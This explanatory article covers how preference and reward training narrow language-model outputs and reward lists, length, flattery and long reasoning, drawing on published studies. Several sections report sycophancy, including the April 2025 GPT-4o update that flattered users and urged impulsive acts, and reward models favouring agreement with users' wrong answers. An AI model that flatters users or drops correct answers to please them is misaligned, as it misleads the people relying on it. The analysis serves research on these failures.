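When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer the optimum favours. In one simulation, an answer with reward 1.0 starts out about 6.7 times less likely than an answer with reward 0.75. The two become equally likely at β = 0.25/log 6.7, or about 0.13, and the optimum favours the higher-reward answer only when β is below this value.

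GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective itself specifies collapse, so collapse is not a failure to optimise it. That is convincing when rewards are slightly unequal. When they are exactly equal, the formula only preserves an existing imbalance, so if a model that once told many coffee jokes now tells the same one every time, something else must favour that joke.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that people favour it because it is familiar. They call this typicality bias, and they base it on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met before and to take text that is easy to read as truer and better. They use log π_ref(y|x) as a measure of familiarity, since a model trained on a vast amount of writing gives conventional text a high probability. The reward then becomes

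r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1+α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose three equally good jokes have shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent in the reference model. When α equals β, the power is 2, and the squared shares (0.36, 0.09 and 0.01) rescale to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. When α is five times β, the power is 6, and the first joke's share rises to 98.5 per cent. This can happen without anyone preferring that joke in particular, as long as people prefer the more familiar of any two jokes.

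### The evidence for typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* tests the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, the answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

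This is good evidence that the raters favoured more predictable text, but the estimate can't be used directly in the exponent, because the test used log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, a coefficient of 0.57 amounts to about 0.003 on the total for a 200-token answer. The exponent would then be 1.03 at β = 0.1, which is hardly any sharpening, and about 1.3 at β = 0.01. Typicality bias could still matter greatly for short answers or very small β, but the estimate doesn't establish that it is the main cause of collapse.

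Matching answers on correctness also does not control for other kinds of quality. An improbable answer may be clumsy or hard to follow, and raters would be right to mark it down. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of language models as judges of writing, cites evidence that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range. It concludes that a fair test of a taste for novelty must hold value fixed. Its main finding is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the same model favours predictable writing when acting as a judge.

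Reward models may also favour familiar text for reasons unrelated to the raters, since developers usually build them from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2. When prompts asked for something good, those built on Llama favoured words for agency (roughly, ambition and achievement), and those built on Gemma favoured words for communion (warmth and connection). Even before any post-training, each underlying language model gave higher probabilities to the same kind of word as the reward models built on it. The comparison covers only two model families and 82 nouns, but it suggests that some of what looks like human taste in a reward comes from the reward model's pretraining.

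### Why real training can narrow further than the optimum

Training can miss the optimum and produce a narrower range of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave full reward for either answer. According to their formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same as in the reference model. Instead, across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which was more likely at the start.

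Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the cause in the way training maximises average reward. Let p_i be the current probability of answer i, and let its advantage a_i be its reward minus the model's current average reward. In an idealised version of training without a penalty, the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

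d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

The probabilities on the right-hand side create a feedback loop. An answer that comes up more often gets more reinforcement, which makes it come up more often still. Suppose A and B are both correct and earn a reward of 1, with probabilities of 50 and 30 per cent, and the other 20 per cent of answers are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The log of the ratio of A's probability to B's then grows at 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04 per unit of time, even though both answers earn the same reward.

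Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their equation supports. If every answer the model might give earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the ratio of A to B would stop changing. The drift depends on some answers being worse than others, and it slows as training removes the worse ones. With only 2 per cent of answers wrong and the same ratio of A to B, the rate would be about 0.005.

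In one simulation, a program earned a reward for reaching any of several equally good regions of a two-dimensional grid. Under a standard reinforcement-learning method, it almost always went to the same region, despite a bonus for variety. Dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome broke the feedback loop in which more frequent outcomes get reinforced more often, and the program then reached all the regions.

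A KL penalty counters the drift by pulling equally rewarded answers back towards their original ratio. With a small β the pull is weak, which plausibly explains why some runs settled on 1. Chance could also contribute, since a model that happens to write only 1s for a while gets no reward for writing 2s.

Models trained directly on comparisons, with methods like DPO, can also collapse for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. *ECHO* (2026) traces this to the hidden state, the set of internal numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities. During training, the same shift in these numbers can build up for both preferred and rejected answers. Because training compares the two, the shift nearly cancels out and is barely penalised. Once it makes one token more likely than those the model would otherwise have predicted, the vocabulary collapses.

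Such a model can still rank pairs of answers well. Across the training runs in *ECHO*, accuracy at ranking unseen pairs correlated at −0.78 with an outside judge's assessment. Developers who watch only the ranking score could therefore miss the collapse or even select for it.

### How far the penalty protects rare answers

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a simple mathematical objection to any claim that models collapse. Its corollary states that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum under a KL penalty does too, so the model "cannot collapse" to a single answer or a few.

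The premise is correct, since exp(r/β) is never zero. The conclusion follows only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. The behaviour that fell from 2 to 0.04 per cent still has a positive probability, but a user would need about 2,000 answers to have an even chance of seeing it. An answer that is 10⁴³ times less likely than its rival will never appear in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues instead require every high-reward answer to have a high probability, which is closer to what users would mean by variety.

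The guarantee also applies only if developers use the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert says developers now typically use a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no penalty at all. The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3 leave it out. When Lambert's team trained a model to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

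Without a penalty, the formula for the optimum no longer applies, and nothing in the objective favours keeping answers that score below the maximum. In practice, the model may still stay fairly close to its starting point. Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to find the good solutions nearest to the original model. This limits how far the model drifts overall, but any particular rare answer can still disappear.

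### Models that vary more than people do

Some measurements show that post-training greatly narrows the range of text a model is likely to produce, though it may not always concentrate probability. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a study by Yang and Holtzman that estimated how many plausible next steps a model has at each point in a text. The number fell from about 12 in pretrained models to about 1.2 after post-training. Over ten independent steps, that would cut the number of plausible continuations from about 62 billion to about six.

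Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people and found that a model's answers can be either more or less varied than human ones. They measured how similar two independent answers to the same prompt are on average, and divided the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are more alike than people's. They tested two Gemma and two Qwen models, all already post-trained.

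On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so their answers had between a third and two thirds of the effective variety of human answers. The fourth model was close to the human level. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers. Both Qwen models were more varied, including the larger one, which had been less varied than humans on the surveys.

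This refutes the idea that language models are always less varied than people, but it doesn't contradict the amplification formula. The formula compares a model with its own reference model, while Skobelev and colleagues compared finished models with people. A model can lose much of its original variety and still have more than a human group, if it started with enough. The programming comparison may exaggerate the models' variety, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python and could be wrong in many ways.

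In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, cited by Skobelev and colleagues, RLHF reduced the variety of a model's summaries, as expected from the formula, but made no meaningful difference to variety when the model followed general instructions. How much a preference grows in practice therefore depends on the task and the details of training, and can't be predicted from the optimum alone.

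## Why lists, length and agreeable answers are rewarded

Preference training can turn a small difference in reward into a near-certain habit, so a model's defaults depend heavily on which features of an answer raise its reward, even slightly. Lists, length and a friendly tone often do. Sometimes people do prefer these features, but sometimes they want something that tends to come with them, such as a fuller answer, and the reward model learns to reward the visible feature instead.

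### How a visible feature comes to earn reward

Suppose the people comparing answers about the wool stain care most about completeness, and the more complete answer usually has a list. A reward model that judges completeness poorly can still predict many of their choices by scoring lists higher. This becomes a problem once a language model trains on those scores, because a list raises the score even when it contains no more advice, and bullets are easier to add than useful steps.

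*Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports which of 50 automatically discovered features best predicted people's choices between answers in two public datasets. In HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons from Anthropic, a structure of "clear, distinct sections" was among the strongest predictors that an answer would be chosen. In SHP, which draws on votes from Reddit, people tended to prefer longer and more detailed answers. These correlations can't show whether people liked the sections and length themselves or the content that came with them.

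A reward model that relies on such features can score a false answer above a true one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to why leaves change colour in autumn. One opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs with bold phrases, and invents an "autumn hormone". The other explains correctly, in two plain sentences, that chlorophyll fades and other pigments show through. The reward model FsfairX gave the false answer −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. Under the Bradley–Terry model that is nearly a tie (50.4 to 49.6 per cent), which is a poor result when one of the answers is false.

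Larger tests show the same weakness. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, FsfairX picked the better answer 95 per cent of the time when it was the longer of the two and 78 per cent when it was the shorter. A second reward model, GRM, had almost no such gap. But on RM-Bench, which varies style more deliberately, GRM fell from 87 per cent when the better answer had the more elaborate style to 46 per cent when it had the plainer one. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, far larger than the other two, fell from 93 to 52 per cent, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

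### Changing one feature at a time

To find out what people like about an answer, researchers have to change one feature and keep the rest the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (validating the user and echoing their language) and vagueness.

They used GPT-4o to answer 100 questions for each feature and then to rewrite each answer with more of that feature. For instance, a sentence on the benefits of exercise became a numbered list of the same benefits. Because rewriting can also change an answer in unintended ways, they had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other instead of with the original, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both.

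Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people also judged each pair by majority vote. For vagueness, where the questions were about research on language processing, the researchers judged the pairs themselves. The other judges were crowdworkers in the United States and Britain.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature is chosen. Miscalibration is the share in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's. People may have the same skew as a model, so a high skew isn't a fault in itself.

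The reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5 per cent of pairs. They chose the longer answer in 60.1 per cent, while people did so in only 33.7 per cent. Averaged over all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

The researchers also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices that the models and people made. The average correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, so the features tended to be rewarded even though they slightly put people off. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, which understates the problem because the correlations have opposite signs.

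Jargon is an example of how that can happen. All four reward models were trained on the same collection of comparisons, Skywork, and the researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, perhaps because people who use technical terms often know the subject. When the researchers added jargon without changing the content, people chose the version with jargon in only 20.9 per cent of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 47.5 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the rewrites used heavy jargon, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" for healthy blood pressure. But the models' choices were much closer to the pattern in their training data than to people's opinion of jargon by itself.

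### People choose lists too

On structure, the reward models agreed with people more closely than on any other feature. They chose the structured version about as often as people did, and the two conflicted in only 13 to 15 per cent of pairs. Part of this agreement is arithmetic. If a model picks the version with more of a feature in a share m of pairs, and people do so in a share h, choices made independently would conflict in a share

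m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

With both shares at 0.895, that is 19 per cent. The models therefore did only a little better than chance at finding the cases where people preferred the answer without a list, though they did learn correctly that people usually pick the list.

The human judges also agreed with each other more about structure than about some other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random would average between 71 and 75 per cent, depending on whether they used the option of calling a tie. The judges averaged 80.7 per cent on structure, but only 71.9 on length and 74.1 on sycophancy, so much of the disagreement between models and people on those two features may be noise in the human votes.

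When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators in the Skywork data chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward lead of 0.64. According to the amplification formula, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a list by about 600. The habit of writing lists therefore partly reflects people's choices, but training makes it far more uniform than those choices were.

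These results do not show whether people want lists as a general habit. The test questions were single sentences of the kind people type into a search engine, and many of them suit a list. Each judge saw at most three pairs per feature, too few to grow tired of the format.

### Length in newer reward models

Developers have known about the reward for length for years, and several now select their training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether it persists in five open reward models: an older one built on the language model DeBERTa, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. For school mathematics problems, they paired a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length, about 170 words. They then had a language model pad the correct solution to nearly 480 words and repeated the comparison. A reward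 model unaffected by length would choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

The table gives these results in its first two columns. The last two come from a test of agreement with the user, discussed below.

| Reward model | Picks short correct solution over wrong one | Picks padded correct solution over wrong one | Sides with user's wrong answer | Sides with user's right answer |
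|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 99.6% |

In mathematics, DeBERTa could distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones only when the correct solution was also longer. The four newer models were more likely to choose a wrong solution when the correct one was padded. Yet on the general questions of RewardBench 2, the newer models' rewards still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because longer answers to open questions are often better. The newer models seem to penalise padding in mathematics but to have kept the association between length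 and reward elsewhere.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on open questions where people had preferred the shorter answer. They drew 1,000 pairs from a public set of 140,000 human comparisons. In each pair, the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and at least as heavily formatted. The five reward models tested, whose origins partly overlap with those of the models above, agreed with the person in 33 per cent of cases on average.

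That figure is hard to interpret because a test built only from votes against the longer answer also includes careless and eccentric votes, which a good reward model should not match. Careless or eccentric votes are less likely to explain the differences between the five models, since all were tested on the same set. The best model agreed with 51 per cent of the votes and the worst, built on Mistral 7B, with 20 per cent.

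Liu and colleagues then used the Mistral reward model to train two small language models. One model's answers grew from an average of 274 words to 331, and the other's from 301 to 318. A separate judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated both models as more needlessly wordy and more sycophantic than before. It also rated their quality slightly higher, so the training achieved some of the intended improvement.

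### Reward for the style of particular models

Reward models also respond to something less visible than length. Fein and colleagues asked whether an answer earns more when it reads like the work of a certain language model. For each of ten models m, they computed how probable the model finds an answer y to prompt x, as the log-probability per byte of text, s_m(x,y). Ordinary, fluent text is probable under every model, so they subtracted the median for the other nine:

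Δs_m(x,y) = s_m(x,y) − median of s_p(x,y) over the other models p

A high Δs_m means that an answer is more typical of model m than of the other models. Across 4,800 answers written by 24 language models, Δs_m correlated with reward in all five reward models. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, positive for some and negative for others. Squaring these larger correlations shows that one model's style is associated with 4 to 16 per cent of the variation in the reward rankings.

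Fein and colleagues call this contamination, which is a stronger claim than a correlation supports. Some of the ten models may write better than others, and answers resembling theirs would then deserve a higher reward. The negative correlations could have the same explanation, with weaker models' styles earning a lower reward. The finding does fit the earlier evidence that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on.

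### Praise, agreement, apology and hedging

People often describe language models as too polite, but politeness covers several habits, and reward models treat them differently.

Praise is the mildest of these biases. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the sycophantic rewrites mostly added warmth, such as by calling the user's question insightful. People chose the warmer version about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. But three general-purpose language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs. A developer who replaces human judges with a language model could therefore end up with more flattery.

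Older reward models did respond to a positive tone. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many points various features added to the scores of a small OpenAssistant reward model, before and after it was trained on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF. Positive sentiment and eloquence both earned reward alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. Rewriting answers to sound more positive made the scores more likely to contradict the human choice. But the training reduced the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 points to 0.81, so in this case learning from human comparisons weakened a superficial preference.

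Agreement with a mistaken user is more serious. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model gave the right answer its highest score, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. As the table shows, every model favoured a wrong suggestion in a substantial share of cases. The Allen Institute's model is the clearest example, because it favoured the user's answer almost always when it was right and still 58 per cent of the time when it was wrong. DeBERTa's 63 per cent means less, because the model did no better when the suggestion was correct. Any suggestion seems to have upset its scoring.

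Models tend to apologise when a user objects, but the harm comes from abandoning a correct answer. Shapira and colleagues' study of sycophancy included prompts in which the user doubts a correct answer and asks whether the model is sure. Reward models scored replies that abandoned the answer above replies that kept it slightly more often on these prompts than on prompts where the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. This comparison covers only the substance of the replies, and a model could apologise for the confusion and still keep its answer.

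Hedging is different because reward models score it lower. Fein and colleagues put a phrase of self-doubt ("I'm not entirely sure") in front of correct answers to factual and mathematical questions. On average, this made the five reward models prefer the correct answer to a confident wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often. They also usually preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one, when the reverse would be better. If language models still hedge a lot, they probably learned to do so from something else, such as example answers or rules about sensitive subjects. We can learn little from this test about the advice to see a doctor or a lawyer that users also call hedging.

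### From kind raters to agreement with errors

Shapira and colleagues offer the most complete account of how agreement comes to earn reward. They consider a prompt x that contains a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between the two groups can give one a lead over the other. For each such pair, let P be the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer. The bias in the comparisons is then

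B(x) = average of log[P/(1 − P)] over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer

As before, the logarithm is the difference between two scores, so B(x) is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the other answers. Light training makes agreement with the error more common when B(x) is positive and less common when it is negative. Under heavier training, the few highest-scoring answers matter more than the average, as with the bulleted answers in the previous section.

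Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative B(x) if people strongly prefer the correction in a few cases. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent prefer it in the tenth. The agreeing answers win about 54 per cent of all choices. But the average log-odds of choosing them are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

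The bias is towards whatever the user believes, rather than towards one side of a debate. Raters may favour an answer that supports one user's view and also favour an answer that supports another user's opposite view, so collecting comparisons from both sides doesn't cancel the bias out.

Raters may prefer the supportive answer because they find it kinder, even when they don't share the belief expressed in the prompt, or because they do share it. If they share it, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person certainly holds the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

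They did test how often real reward models have such a gap. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model's answers. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

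This result supports the step from reward to behaviour. The earlier step, from biased raters to a biased reward, rests on the proof, because the experiment started with finished reward models and did not measure the raters whose judgements trained them. The result also means that the reward favoured correcting the user on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts.

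Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports replacing human raters with explicit rules or oversight by AI models. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results give reason to doubt AI oversight, at least for models of that generation, because all three AI judges they tested favoured flattery much more than people did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model becoming too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

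OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a fuller account on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to that account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

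A made-up example shows how a small change in weights can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the overall score by 0.14 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the score by 0.02, so training pushes towards it.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published neither the weights nor a version trained without the new signal, so it is weaker evidence than the like-for-like comparison in the later audit of the goblins. The explanation fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, since the person who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is usually the one who wrote the prompt.

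The checks before release failed for a related reason. The tests OpenAI required before a launch did not include one for sycophancy, and its other automated tests looked good. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to win approval was likely to do well. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. It has since called that the wrong decision, and said it would block future launches over such problems even when user trials look good.

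## Why models reason step by step by default, and what it displaces

Human approval plays a smaller part in step-by-step reasoning than in flattery. Models learn to reason this way partly from preference training, which favours answers that include an explanation, and partly from training that doesn't use preference judgments.

Models can reason step by step in the answer itself or before it. A model asked for the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod may explain in its answer that a metre contains 100 centimetres. A reasoning model also writes a separate text before it answers, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Apps often hide or shorten this trace, which can run to more than a thousand tokens even for a question like this.

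### Where the habit comes from

Preference training encourages models to explain their steps inside the answer, because length and detail often earn reward. The evidence for this is indirect, since the studies of length and detail didn't add or remove steps while keeping the rest of the answer the same. But models without a separate reasoning trace do write out their working. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave hard puzzles and competition mathematics to GPT-4o, which has no such trace, and it used an average of 694 tokens per problem.

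Long reasoning traces have a different origin. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how the open model Olmo 3 Think acquired them. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million traces written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied DPO, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 105,000 prompts, without a KL penalty. Neither the copied traces nor the verifiable rewards depend on people comparing answers, so this part of the habit comes from post-training but not from RLHF in the strict sense.

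A checkable reward depends only on the final answer, yet it changes the reasoning too. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, write the training update as

∇J = E[r(â,a) · ∇ log π(c,â|x)]

Here J is the expected reward, x is the problem, c is the trace, â is the model's answer and a is the correct one. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The reward r depends only on the two answers, but when the model's answer is correct, the update makes both the answer and the whole trace more likely, including phrases that contributed nothing.

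Suppose a model reasons at length in half of its attempts at some hard problems. It is right 70 per cent of the time when it does so and 30 per cent of the time when it answers at once. If each round of training imitated only the correct attempts, it would multiply the odds of long reasoning by 7/3. Long reasoning would grow from 50 per cent of attempts to 84 per cent after two rounds and 99 per cent after five. On an easy problem that the model solves either way, the multiplier is 1. The reward then neither encourages nor discourages long reasoning, and a habit learned on hard problems can carry over to easy ones.

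Zhang and colleagues trained a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with checkable rewards and looked for three-word sequences that kept recurring across its attempts at the same problem. They found restatements of the problem, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem...", and standard algebraic steps. The number of algebraic sequences grew fastest, rising between training steps 50 and 200 from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on new ones. Most of the growing uniformity therefore extended to new problems.

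### Switching the reasoning off

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes a model's answers more alike. They inserted an empty reasoning trace at the start of each reply from Olmo 3 Think, a 7-billion-parameter model, so that it had to answer at once. They used 15 tasks and drew 16 answers to every prompt. They measured variety as the average distance between pairs of embeddings of the final answers, excluding the traces. A score of 0 means that all 16 answers have the same meaning.

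The table gives results for seven of the tasks, with changes in quality in percentage points. Quality is measured by accuracy in the first four rows and, in the other three, by win rate in comparisons decided by a judge model.

| Task | Change in quality without reasoning | Variety, pretrained model | Variety, Think with reasoning | Variety, Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −18 | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
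| Algebra (MATH) | −28 | 0.146 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| Geometry (MATH) | −32 | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.089 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | −32 | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 |
| General requests (Alpaca) | 0 | 0.319 | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Story writing | −4 | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −48 | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |

Without reasoning, accuracy fell sharply in mathematics and programming, while the quality of stories and answers to general requests hardly changed. In Karouzos and colleagues' measurements, variety rose on all three summarisation tasks, although they write that it recovered in no case. For summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the pretrained model's 0.353. The news summaries also became much worse, so some of the extra variety probably comes from errors. On the other twelve tasks, variety averaged 0.118 both with and without reasoning, compared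 with 0.313 for the pretrained model.

On those twelve tasks, the narrowing comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and not from reasoning before an answer. Reasoning *training* may still have contributed, because the copied examples that taught Olmo to reason also taught it how to word its conclusions, and an empty trace doesn't undo that training. The format was also unfamiliar to the model, which may explain part of the fall in accuracy.

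A comparison of two models with equal accuracy supports the same reading. Without reasoning, Olmo 3 Think and a version trained on checkable mathematics rewards straight after pretraining each solved about 49 per cent of the algebra problems. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised that version's accuracy by 15 points but Think's by only 7, because Think's correct answers were half as varied and its repeated attempts added less information.

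d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, made a similar check on problems with several valid solutions, such as colouring a network so that no two neighbours match. Disabling reasoning lowered both correctness and the number of different correct solutions in every deployed model they tested. The number of solutions falls partly because correctness does. If P is the chance that an answer is correct, and q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, then K attempts yield on average

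Σ_c [1 − (1 − P·q_c)^K]

different correct solutions. This falls with P even when the shares stay the same. The chance that two correct answers differ, 1 − Σ_c q_c², doesn't depend on P, and on this measure the effect of disabling reasoning varied from model to model. Switching off the trace is therefore not a dependable way to get more varied answers, and it usually costs accuracy.

### Long reasoning on easy questions

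Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much models reason when they hardly need to. Their 1,460 easy questions include simple mathematics and general questions from 72 fields. They kept a general question only if Llama 4 Maverick, which doesn't produce a reasoning trace, gave the expected answer in all eight attempts. A second set contains 610 hard puzzles and competition problems. Several models can run with reasoning on or off, which allows a comparison of the two modes in the same model.

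| Model | Easy questions, reasoning off | Easy questions, reasoning on | Reasoning tokens per easy question | Hard problems, reasoning off | Hard problems, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | 32.1% | 58.3% |

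Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often spend hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without doing better. Their figures support the claim about tokens more than the claim about accuracy. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's error rate fell from 2.6 to 0.7 per cent and Qwen3 8B's from 4.1 to 1.9 per cent, so more than half of their few errors disappeared. The selection of questions also exaggerates the contrast between easy and hard questions. The researchers chose easy general questions that a model had already answered reliably without reasoning, and kept a type of hard problem only if a small model with reasoning beat a much larger one without it.

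Step-by-step reasoning seems to help less on easy questions as models grow. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) tested 14 models on questions that a bright middle-school pupil could answer, and found that reasoning helped most in models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Reasoning training does not have to produce very long traces. On the easy questions, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used 154 reasoning tokens on average and answered 97.1 per cent correctly, while Magistral Small, from the French company Mistral, used 3,303 and answered 95.7 per cent.

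Superficial cues seem to trigger much of the excess reasoning. Models reasoned longer when the answer was a number, even if the question only asked for a simple fact. In multiple-choice questions, each added irrelevant option lengthened the trace by about 42 tokens. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that post-training on so much mathematics leads models to treat numbers as a sign that a calculation is needed. This would help explain why a habit that is useful in competition problems also appears in a question about a steel rod.

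A large part of the reasoning trace comes after the model has its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five reasoning models on five benchmarks and put this part at 41 to 52 per cent of reasoning tokens, which the models used to check, rephrase and rederive the result. The paper classes all of it as redundant, which is a little harsh, since the model can't know that a check is unnecessary until it has done it.

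Reasoning for too long can also make answers less accurate. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six models lost between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points of accuracy to overthinking, averaged over tests of mathematics, science and programming. The amount of overthinking is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. The average loss was 17 points on graduate-level science questions but less than 2 on a standard set of mathematics problems, where the models overthought most.

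### Asking for less reasoning, or a different kind

Users can shorten the reasoning somewhat by asking, but this doesn't come close to removing the default. When Aggarwal and colleagues told Qwen3 models not to overthink, the average trace on easy questions fell from 1,493 tokens to 1,147, which is still long for trivial questions, and accuracy stayed at 96.7 per cent. On hard problems the same request reduced tokens by 6 per cent and accuracy by about one point. "Let's think step by step", a phrase people adopted in 2022 to make models reason at all, lengthened the traces on easy questions by 10 per cent.

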